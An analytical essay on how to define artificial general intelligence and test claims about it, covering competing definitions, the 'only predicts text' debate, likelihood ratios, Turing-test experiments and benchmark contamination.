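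To show that a system falls short of "competent", a critic needs evidence that it does worse than the median skilled adult on too many tasks, and a few bad failures are not enough. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* in early 2026 that models had not reached this level, partly because they were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects that took more than a couple of days. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. It is also stronger evidence that models fail Geoffrey Hinton's definition, which Todd quotes and which requires a machine to be at least as good as humans at "nearly all" cognitive things, than that they fail a definition requiring only most of them. But Morris and colleagues single out metacognitive tasks, such as planning and judging one's own work, so a serious weakness there would count for more.

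The grid is vague about which tasks belong on the list and how many a system has to master. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, proposes five levels of generality instead of two, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the two schemes side by side. The five levels are better for systems that are neither narrow nor fully general. But one of them requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains, and someone still has to decide what counts as a domain.

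Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for roughly the "competent" level, which they describe as the human median on most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than the median of skilled adults, since the median adult can't write a working program or read an X-ray. Even so, they judge that current models, though already superhuman in many respects, are "not yet general enough". They knew of at least some of the results of autumn 2026, because their report cites OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

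### Economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is about usefulness in paid jobs, so an olympiad medal matters only as far as it predicts performance in them. A system fails if people still do half or more of the work better, or if it needs too much direction to count as highly autonomous. Applying the test requires knowing which jobs count, whose performance the system must beat and at what cost.

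Whether a system meets a definition based on "most" work can depend on what one counts. For example, an economy might have five occupations and 100 workers. Three desk occupations employ ten people each at 80,000 dollars a year, and two manual ones employ 35 each at 30,000. A system that outperforms people in all the desk jobs and none of the manual ones covers 60 per cent of occupations, 53 per cent of wages and 30 per cent of workers. It is AGI if "most" refers to occupations or wages, but not if it refers to workers. Anyone who wants to leave out manual work has to state that, because the charter doesn't exclude it.

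"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker, the best one or whoever would otherwise get the job. Todd thinks OpenAI's definition requires that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, which is stricter than "most". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a more exact test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it on the strength of its work without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money. The test specifies how to count jobs and who judges the AI, but Mann uses it to define "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. An applicant can also be worth hiring without outperforming the people already in the job.

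The charter doesn't mention cost. A system that keeps a firm's accounts perfectly for a million dollars a month outperforms the bookkeeper, but no firm would buy it. If cost counts, a system can become AGI just by getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which would bring a billion-dollar task down to about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Once machines do a job cheaply, that job may also stop accounting for much of the economy's value, so a careful version of the definition would fix the list of jobs and their wages at a stated date.

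According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote the company's principles in 2026 to focus more on the present and less on a future AGI. Anyone who applies the charter's definition to a recent OpenAI claim should first check that the speaker still uses that definition.

### Resemblance to clear cases

Chen and colleagues don't need an exact threshold for their comparison with clear cases, a person and a pocket calculator. People often apply everyday concepts without one. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness, which nobody can reduce to a single factor such as muscle mass. A doctor can still tell a fit patient from an unfit one, and running, swimming and jumping all provide evidence.

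Fletcher and Khan mention that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade and that Excel calculates complex financial formulas instantly, but nobody calls either of them AGI. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. He describes a calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. One superhuman skill is therefore not proof of AGI, but this distinction doesn't show how much skill a general system needs.

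It is hard to show that a system fails this kind of definition, because its admirers can answer each difference a critic points out with another resemblance. The definition becomes testable if the person making the claim names the important features in advance. For example, if one of them is the ability to recover from an unexpected setback, a system that repeatedly fails to do so counts against the claim. A borderline system may still get no clear verdict, which would be accurate but of little use to someone whose decision depends on the answer.

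### What "human-level" means

Most of these definitions refer to human performance, and "can do what a human can" has at least three meanings. It can mean matching one typical person, the best expert at each task, or everyone working together.

Suppose a nurse, a programmer and a translator each score 90 out of 100 at their own work and 10 at the other two jobs. A machine that scores 40 at all three beats the typical person at each, since the median score is 10, and it has more breadth than any of the three people. But no employer would choose it over the specialist, and it falls far short of what the three could do as a team. All of these are correct comparisons with human performance. Todd prefers the comparison with specialists, because employers don't hire people at random. That makes sense for predicting effects on jobs, but no individual meets that standard in every field.

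Even matching the typical person is a harder standard than it seems. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, on ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They distinguish a system that scores above the sample's median on all ten from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but many ordinary people must still fall below the median on at least one faculty. A machine that does the same has a kind of weakness that most people share.

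"Everyone together" is a far higher standard, and Genewein and colleagues reserve it for superintelligence. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They specify the year because people achieve more with better tools, and without a fixed date humanity could in theory match any superintelligence by building one first.

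Fletcher and Khan's comparison of company definitions shows other differences in wording. Google requires a system to be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", so matching humans is enough, whereas OpenAI requires it to outperform them. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says AGI often means matching human performance at all tasks. A system could therefore meet Google's definition but fail the other two.

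### Objections to the concept

Some researchers would rather not use the concept. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the word "general" because human intelligence is itself specialised. Chollet provides good evidence that it is. People are close to the best possible at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but do very badly when asked for the longest one. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but effectively can't in four. These limits rule out any definition that requires success at every conceivable task, but not one that requires only the range of a human. This is why Chollet thinks AI research should use human tasks as its reference.

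David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, prefers to talk about several dimensions of intelligence. Two systems can then differ without either being more intelligent overall. But with this approach, there is no yes or no answer to whether a system is AGI until someone decides how much each dimension matters.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop "intelligence" and keep "generality", which they define as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. They found that models that did well on ARC-AGI were not reliably the ones users preferred, which is a reason to doubt that a single property explains both results. They also note that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only at the hardest tasks and another at trivial ones. Their approach doesn't require a permanent list of tasks, but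 it needs a representative sample, and what that sample should represent is again a matter of choice.

### AGI relative to a choice of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines an agent as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The agent must also meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, robustness to small changes and well-calibrated confidence. Majumdar concludes that the statement "this system is AGI" is undefined, neither true nor false, unless a distribution is specified.

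In Majumdar's basic argument, an agent that does well at one task and badly at another passes if only the first task comes up and fails if only the second does. This is correct, and it holds for any system that fails at something, including every human. The same reasoning applies to "she is a good driver", which depends on the roads and the weather, but people understand that sentence because they assume ordinary roads. The other definitions also contain a choice of tasks. Legg and Hutter give most weight to simple environments, and OpenAI to work that people pay for. Majumdar's argument shows that a speaker has to state such a choice, but it doesn't show that every choice is arbitrary.

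Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make an agent stop being AGI. The proof doesn't support this in general. The breadth condition allows the agent to fail at a share of tasks, and the change has to be large enough to push its failures over that limit. If the limit is 5 per cent and the agent now fails at 1 per cent, more than 4 per cent of the mix has to change. A tiny change is enough only if the agent is at the limit. The theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. According to Majumdar, an agent fails the robustness condition if some small alteration makes it do noticeably worse on any positive share of tasks. But that condition also allows some failures, and the proof works only if the allowed share is zero.

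Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. The claim relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no general procedure can decide any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, unless all programs have that property or none do. Majumdar therefore assumes that AGI is a matter of behaviour and that some agents have it while others don't. Both assumptions are reasonable within this definition.

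Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents all have to stay within a fixed budget. If an agent has to stop within an hour, a tester can run it for an hour and see what it does. If the list of tasks is also finite, the tester can in principle try them all and calculate the result. An infinite family of tasks might make the question undecidable again, but that would need a different proof.

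Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible program, so testers can still gather good evidence about a particular one. If they draw 1,000 tasks at random from the agreed distribution and the agent succeeds at all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such tasks. This evidence is weaker than a proof and can't settle a case right at the threshold, but nobody has a proof of a human employee's abilities either. So a claim that a system is AGI should specify the mix of tasks and the budget as well as the system, definition, test and threshold.

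### Three cases under each definition

Applying a definition to familiar cases quickly shows what it measures. All of these definitions correctly exclude a calculator, but a typical adult also fails the ones that require outperforming people at most paid work or matching the median specialist at most skilled tasks. Someone who uses OpenAI's definition to deny that a model has general intelligence would therefore have to deny it of most people as well. That definition can still be a good threshold for large economic effects.

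The last column refers to a leading model of late 2026, such as Astra, with its usual tools.

| Definition | Pocket calculator | Typical adult | Leading model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Very low score | Score unknown, and no pass mark | Score unknown, and no pass mark |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | Fails, since it learns nothing | Passes, since human learning is the reference | Unsettled: it learns new tasks from instructions, but its relevant training is hard to measure |
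| Performance and breadth (Morris and colleagues) | Level 0 | About "emerging" when compared with skilled adults | At least "emerging"; Genewein and colleagues judge it not yet general enough for "competent" |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Fails | Fails | Not shown; depends on how one counts jobs, and on manual work and cost |
| Resemblance to clear cases (Chen and colleagues) | Clear case of no general intelligence | Clear case of general intelligence | Passes according to Chen and colleagues; their critics disagree |
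| Relative to a task distribution (Majumdar) | Fails, since it can't learn, even if every task is arithmetic | Depends on the tasks and the budget | Depends on the tasks and the budget |

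## State what "it only predicts text" would rule out

Even after both sides agree on a definition of AGI, a sceptic may say that no language model can meet it because a language model only predicts text. This claim is testable only if the sceptic says what a system that only predicts text could never do.

### Three senses of "text predictor"

"It only predicts text" can mean that developers trained the system to predict text, that it outputs one token at a time, or that it works internally by using patterns of which words tend to occur together, whatever the words are about. Only the third claim implies a limit on what the system can do, and neither of the other two implies the third.

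Suppose a training text contains 10,000 correct sums of three-digit numbers, such as "437 + 285 = 722". One program stores all the sums. Another learns to add column by column and carry. Both predict every answer in the training text, so training loss doesn't distinguish them. But there are 810,000 such sums, and only the program that learned to add can answer the ones missing from the text. A third program might learn only how the last digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers. It would always get that digit right but usually get the whole answer wrong. All three programs were trained only to predict text, yet they have very different limits.

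We learn even less about how a system works from the fact that it produces text one token at a time, because text from any source can be described that way. A mathematician types a proof one character at a time, and an observer who knew enough could give probabilities for the next character, but we couldn't infer from this how the mathematician found the proof.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) describe how a model learns to predict tokens and how the software samples from its probabilities, and conclude from this that its inner process is "driven solely by data correlations". In one example, a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick oil and settles on the battery, but in their view it is only stringing together probable sentences about car trouble. That may be true of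 this answer, which is common in the training text, but the description of training and sampling doesn't establish it. The random draw happens after the model has calculated its probabilities, and Lin accordingly distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample. Floridi and colleagues add that the process is in effect random even without the draw, because training starts from random weights, but that starting point doesn't determine whether the trained weights compute anything more than correlations.

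Writing one token at a time can extend what a model can do, because each new token becomes part of its input. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps than when they answer in a single step. This requires suitable weights, which training isn't guaranteed to find.

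### Block's lookup machine

The most restrictive version of the sceptical claim is that the system has stored all its replies. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible hour of typed conversation in which one person always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. The machine converses as well as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply.

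Block, like Maudlin, was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly. Block concluded only that at least one way of producing replies doesn't count as intelligent, not that an intelligent machine must work as people do. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the argument, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, counts against its intelligence.

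No real language model can be this machine, whoever is right about the concept, because the table would be too large to build, as Maudlin's would. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, texts of 100 tokens. Block considered a rough count of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation and, like Maudlin, replied that his point was conceptual. That reply doesn't support the claim that an existing model works by lookup.

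Most of those 10⁴⁷⁰ texts are gibberish, so the figure overstates what the machine would need. But even if only two of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each step, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ sensible texts, or about 10³⁰. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is far less than one bit per text.

A table of the training text alone would fit on a large hard disk, since four trillion tokens at two bytes each take up eight terabytes. But it would contain at most four trillion passages of 100 tokens, fewer than one in 10¹⁷ of the sensible texts in this example, so almost no long new request would have an entry. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, so lookup can explain particular answers, but not how models answer new requests in general.

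The arithmetic doesn't exclude shortcuts, because one rule can cover more cases than any table. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for keywords in order of rank. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" could get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program could respond to any sentence, with no table of conversations and no grasp of what a father is. Block thought that a modest stock of stored conversations plus some such tricks might do as well as most people in a long test, though he accepted that tricks only postpone the explosion in numbers. Showing that a model isn't a lookup table therefore doesn't show that it reasons. Shortcuts typically fail when someone separates the cue from the right answer.

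### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. This intent is usually about something outside language.

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but A accepts its reply, "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such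 things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

The reasoning behind the story is that text shows which forms occur together, but not how they connect to things. More text adds more forms but not the connection, so a system trained on form alone must eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Bender and Koller also made a prediction that was easy to check. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, complete the words "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict strings of text.

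This prediction was wrong. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12. The model had to work out from two examples that the rule was to add the numbers and then add one. It had no instruction training, so it was close to what Bender and Koller meant by a pure language model.

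Bender and Koller could reply that the model's training text was more than form. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from a collection of Java programs if it contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and the model can recognise them as tests. But the internet is full of worked sums and tested code, so if these count as more than form, the argument applies to few real training sets. They also say the argument doesn't cover systems trained on text together with pictures, or on tasks whose labels specify how pieces of text are related. The leading models of 2026 were trained in both ways, so by Bender and Koller's own account the argument doesn't apply to them.

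The octopus argument has another gap. Bender and Koller say the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of remarks and replies to keep giving good replies without learning meaning. This treats a table of memorised pairs as the only alternative to learning meaning, but Weizenbaum's program handled unlimited inputs with a few rules. Much better rules might be enough to help A with the bear. The two sides would then agree about what the octopus could do and disagree only about whether to call that "meaning".

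### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot strings together forms from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, "but without any reference to meaning". They wrote that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate and without a model of the world or of the reader's mind, and that the text's coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Lin points out that this was one part of a wider critique, which also covered the size of the models, the sources of their data and the harm their text can do.

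The paper makes at least three testable claims. One is that models succeed on tests of understanding by using spurious cues (accidental clues in the wording). If so, removing the cues should remove the success. Experiments on BERT, a Google model from 2018, supported this. In one that Bender and Koller describe, BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments until researchers added negated versions of the items, so that particular words no longer hinted at the answer. Its score then fell to chance. This was strong evidence about BERT on that test, but someone has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the same is true of a newer model.

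The claim about coherence implies that a model's text makes sense only because a generous reader fills in the gaps. This fits the octopus's vague praise of the catapult, but not a program that passes its tests or a proof that a computer has checked, since a reader's generosity doesn't affect those results. The claim that the system has no model of the world is about its internals, where researchers can look for one.

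Kempt and Lavie think the parrot was a good metaphor for earlier models but not for reasoning models, which can use their own intermediate output to find mistakes and try another approach. They still expect this reasoning to be brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense. Floridi and colleagues defend more of the original view. They suggest that when a model beats people at a reasoning test, it may have seen many similar examples in training. If a puzzle has a twist unlike any of those examples, people can adapt "while the LLM may fail". But "may fail" is compatible with any result. A testable version would specify the twist and the size of the effect, for example that the model's error rate will at least double while people's stays about the same.

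### Prediction as compression

Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same training method, arguing that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang. He argued that a language model has to have understood the story to predict the culprit's name when the detective announces it at the end.

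The general argument uses the link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 take 1 + 2.3 + 3.3 = 6.6 bits. Without a model, three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 47 bits. Reducing the training loss therefore means compressing the training text further. Regularities make compression possible. For example, the rule for addition takes less space than the answers in a long enough list of sums. Many of the regularities in text come from the people who wrote it and the world they were describing.

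Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, describes the ideal case. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program that could have produced the text so far. It gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, as Legg and Hutter later did with environments, and averages their predictions. Suppose the text really comes from a random process whose shortest program is K bits long. Then, however long the text is:

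total loss of the predictor ≤ total loss of the true process + K × ln 2

This holds because the average includes the true process with a weight of about 2^(−K). The predictor therefore gives any text at least that fraction of the probability the true process gives it. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so the predictor's loss is higher by at most about K × ln 2. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the extra loss is at most 693 in total, or about 0.0007 per token over a million tokens.

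No computer can run this predictor, for the same reason that none can calculate K in general. Training a language model is also a much more limited search, since it adjusts the weights of one network in small steps. The theorem is about an ideal predictor, so it doesn't show that a real network with a low loss has found the process behind the text.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, added in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes down the product of two primes, followed by the primes, only has to multiply. A predictor has to factor the product to predict the primes that follow. So training a system on human writing doesn't inherently limit it to the writers' abilities. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers this way. His example shows that training rewards abilities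 beyond those of the writers, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

The weakness in the compression argument is that the training loss is an average. Suppose a culprit's name comes up once in a million tokens and there are ten equally likely suspects. On that token, the loss of a model that guesses is ln 10, or 2.3, higher than that of a model that knows the answer. This adds 0.0000023 to its average loss. If commas make up 5 per cent of tokens, making each comma 0.1 per cent more probable reduces the average by 0.00005, over twenty times as much. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss even though only one can solve the mystery. A model can also name the culprit without following the plot, by picking the least suspicious guest or by having read a review of the book.

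Training still slightly rewards solving the mystery, and a bigger network may learn to do it after learning the more common patterns. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks also rewards correct answers directly, so a rare success is no longer outweighed by routine predictions such as where the commas go. The compression argument is therefore a good reason to expect models to learn more than surface patterns, especially where the underlying regularity is common, but it doesn't show which rare problems they can solve.

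### Extrapolation directed by context

In 2025, Bonial and colleagues proposed context-directed extrapolation, a hypothesis that places language models between the parrot and the general reasoner. They revised it in October 2026. They propose that a model learns a vast number of regularities in training, which they call priors. The context determines which priors the model uses, and the model extends them to the new case. A base model needs examples in its input to steer it, as in the sums that ended in 12. After instruction training, a plain request is enough.

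There are good reasons to reject the view that language models only repeat their training text. In one experiment, models read a single definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", meaning to indulge in frivolity. They then interpreted new uses of it correctly, although the phrase could not have been in their training text.

They also cite evidence that this ability depends on the training data. When a sequence of random tokens contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, a model tends to produce B next. A fully general copying rule should work equally well for any tokens, but Niu and colleagues found in 2025 that models copy less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training text. This result fits extrapolation from training data better than it fits a fully general rule.

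Bonial and colleagues go further and argue that language models can't get past understanding on a scale from education research. The scale begins with remembering, followed by understanding and then applying. For example, a student who can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar ones understands the concept, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech of a newly encountered language applies it.

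Their evidence for this ceiling is much weaker, because it comes mostly from older models. In a 2023 study of short stories in which someone makes a social blunder, the best models, from the Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4, while children aged nine to eleven averaged 0.82. Flan-T5 models are far less capable than the models of 2026. A 2024 study found that models did worse on tasks with changed rules, such as arithmetic in base 9, though still better than chance. People also find base 9 harder than base 10, so a drop alone doesn't show whether a model is extrapolating or reasoning generally. Testers have to compare its size with the drop in people's scores on the same items.

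The paper specifies what would support its hypothesis and what would count against it. It predicts that results will vary a great deal on tasks that require applying knowledge when the relevant priors are weak or ambiguous. It also predicts that changing the context while keeping the task's meaning should affect results more than disrupting the cue that selects the priors while keeping the surface wording. This second prediction seems reversed, because if performance depends on that cue, disrupting it should have the larger effect.

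It would count against the hypothesis if a model kept applying knowledge successfully when testers changed the context to rule out help from training priors. Even then, Bonial and colleagues say only that their account would be "incomplete". Ruling out every prior in trillions of tokens is also hard, so testers would need to agree beforehand on what counts as doing so.

Bonial and colleagues apply the hypothesis to text-only models and exclude agents and models with tools, so it makes no prediction about Astra running a computer through a harness. They also concede that the hypothesis is indistinguishable from parroting in base models, because examples in the prompt only lengthen the text the model continues. They see the difference in instruction-trained models, which solve logic puzzles without examples. But those models have trained on many requests followed by answers, so someone who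 holds the parrot view can describe a good answer as another likely continuation.

### What each hypothesis forbids

The claim that a model is a general reasoner must also rule out some results. If the claim is true, the model's performance should not collapse on unfamiliar problems that people can still solve and that are no harder than the familiar ones. There should also be no large fields in which the model can handle only standard problems. If supporters blame every such failure on a badly worded question, the claim becomes as untestable as "it may fail".

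The same system could look up a famous quotation, use a shortcut on a badly designed test, and work out the answer to a new problem. The table therefore treats each hypothesis as a general account of how a system answers, which is how people on both sides usually state it.

| Hypothesis | What it forbids | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup: the system retrieves stored text | Regularly giving sensible answers to long new requests | Ruled out as a general account; still explains some memorised passages |
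| Surface statistics: it combines words by how often they occur together | Continued success once testers remove the cues in the wording; reliably correct results on new problems whose answers a computer can check | The strong version is ruled out by altered arithmetic, invented phrases and new computer-checked proofs; still a live explanation of particular test scores |
| Context-directed extrapolation: it extends regularities from training, as the context directs | Steady success on new problems when those regularities are absent or point to the wrong answer | Alive for text-only models, though the evidence for its ceiling is old; makes no claim about agents with tools |
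| General reasoning: it works out solutions to unfamiliar problems across many fields | A collapse on unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty that people can solve | Alive; depends on how large the drop is and how many fields it affects |

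## Choose a test on which the two sides predict different results

Most results don't help settle the dispute over AGI, because both sides expected them. A good summary of a contract, for example, wouldn't surprise someone who thinks the model is a general reasoner or someone who thinks it is a skilled imitator that reproduces the patterns of human writing but can't work out unfamiliar problems.

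### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. It determines how far the result should move someone's belief:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose a general reasoner would pass a conversation test with a probability of 0.95, and a skilled imitator with a probability of 0.90. Out of 100 systems of each kind, 95 general reasoners and 90 imitators would pass. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that a system was a general reasoner should therefore be about 51 per cent confident (95 out of 185) after it passes. If a more discriminating test had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, 90 general reasoners and ten imitators would pass, and confidence should rise to 90 per cent.

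| Test | General reasoner passes | Skilled imitator passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| More discriminating test | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

Failing the conversation test would be more informative than passing it, so an easy test can still help rule a system out. Passes on an easy test add up if they are independent, but it would take 41 of them to shift belief as much as one pass on the better test. They are rarely independent, because an imitator that passes one friendly chat will probably pass the next.

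People who don't start at even odds can use the same calculation. A sceptic who gives general reasoning a 5 per cent chance should raise that to 32 per cent after the predictor passes the better test, and to 81 per cent after it passes a second, independent test that is just as good.

The two sides have to estimate these probabilities and may disagree about them. Each side should write down its estimates before the test, since anyone can adjust a prediction afterwards to fit the result.

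### The Turing test

In the test Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass for the human, and decides which is which. Turing suggested that if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used an easier version of the test with only one conversation partner. (The cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article.) After five-minute conversations, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, real people 67 per cent, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program, 22 per cent.

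The stricter experiment followed in 2025, and Johnson mentions its main result alongside the argument that AGI has arrived. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator message a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then pick the human after at most five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online recruitment site, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

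Some models received a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, who would have picked it as the human about half the time if they had been guessing.

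| System | Picked as the human, with persona | Picked as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 won 59 per cent of games and ELIZA won 17 per cent. Language models can therefore pass the standard Turing test, at least with a suitable prompt.

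A sceptic can accept all this and reply that prediction trains imitation. Pretraining makes humanlike continuations of human conversations more probable, so a skilled imitator should do well. The interrogators also tested little besides imitation, making small talk in 61 per cent of games and asking about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. To pass, a system that reasoned better than most people would have to conceal that ability.

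The other side can adapt Sutskever's argument about the detective novel and say that the only reliable way to imitate a person who solves a new problem is to solve it. This argument is good when an expert interrogator has an hour and a list of hard problems, but few of these games were like that. Jones and Bergen add that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes against. That doesn't follow, since slang and typing errors might be enough to beat someone who writes stiffly. They also concede that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character.

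The results without the persona are harder for the sceptic to explain by prediction alone. GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, although it had learned from an enormous amount of human conversation. Its later training to sound like an assistant may be the reason, and the persona may simply have reversed the effect of that training.

The version without a persona is also the better test of reasoning, because the model had to work out for itself what would convince a stranger, which the researchers had already done when they supplied the persona. A general reasoner should be better at working this out than an imitator, so GPT-4.5's 36 per cent counts mildly against its being a general reasoner. But GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, so someone would have to repeat the test with Astra to learn anything about it.

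The two sides assign nearly the same probability to a pass with the persona, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Chen and colleagues place this test in the lowest of their three tiers, so their argument doesn't depend on it.

### Contamination

A discriminating test becomes a weak one if an imitator has already seen the answers. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a system's training data. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of the 100 questions in a test and scores 90. If it got all 40 right from memory, it earned its other 50 points on the remaining 60 questions, so its score on those is 83 per cent. In general:

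score on the rest = (total score − memorised share) ÷ (1 − memorised share)

If the model had memorised 80 questions, the same total of 90 would mean only 50 per cent on the rest.

Even the possibility of contamination weakens a test. Suppose an imitator would pass with a probability of 0.10 without contamination, but there is an even chance that it has memorised enough answers to pass with a probability of 0.90. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.50, and a pass raises belief in the claim from 50 per cent to 64 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

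*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect contamination. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the official answers, though none of these were in its input. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the originals. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and answer matched. By this standard, 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into ERNIE. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9 per cent and under 1 per cent.

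They then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from the highest of four models to the lowest. The 17 is a cautious lower figure rather than an estimate of what the model can do on new problems, because only a fifth of the items could still be marked correct. ERNIE got about 86 per cent of those right, compared with 92 per cent of the leaked ones. If it had never seen the remaining items, it was good at school mathematics. But it may have seen items that it didn't happen to recite, so its true ability could lie anywhere in a wide range.

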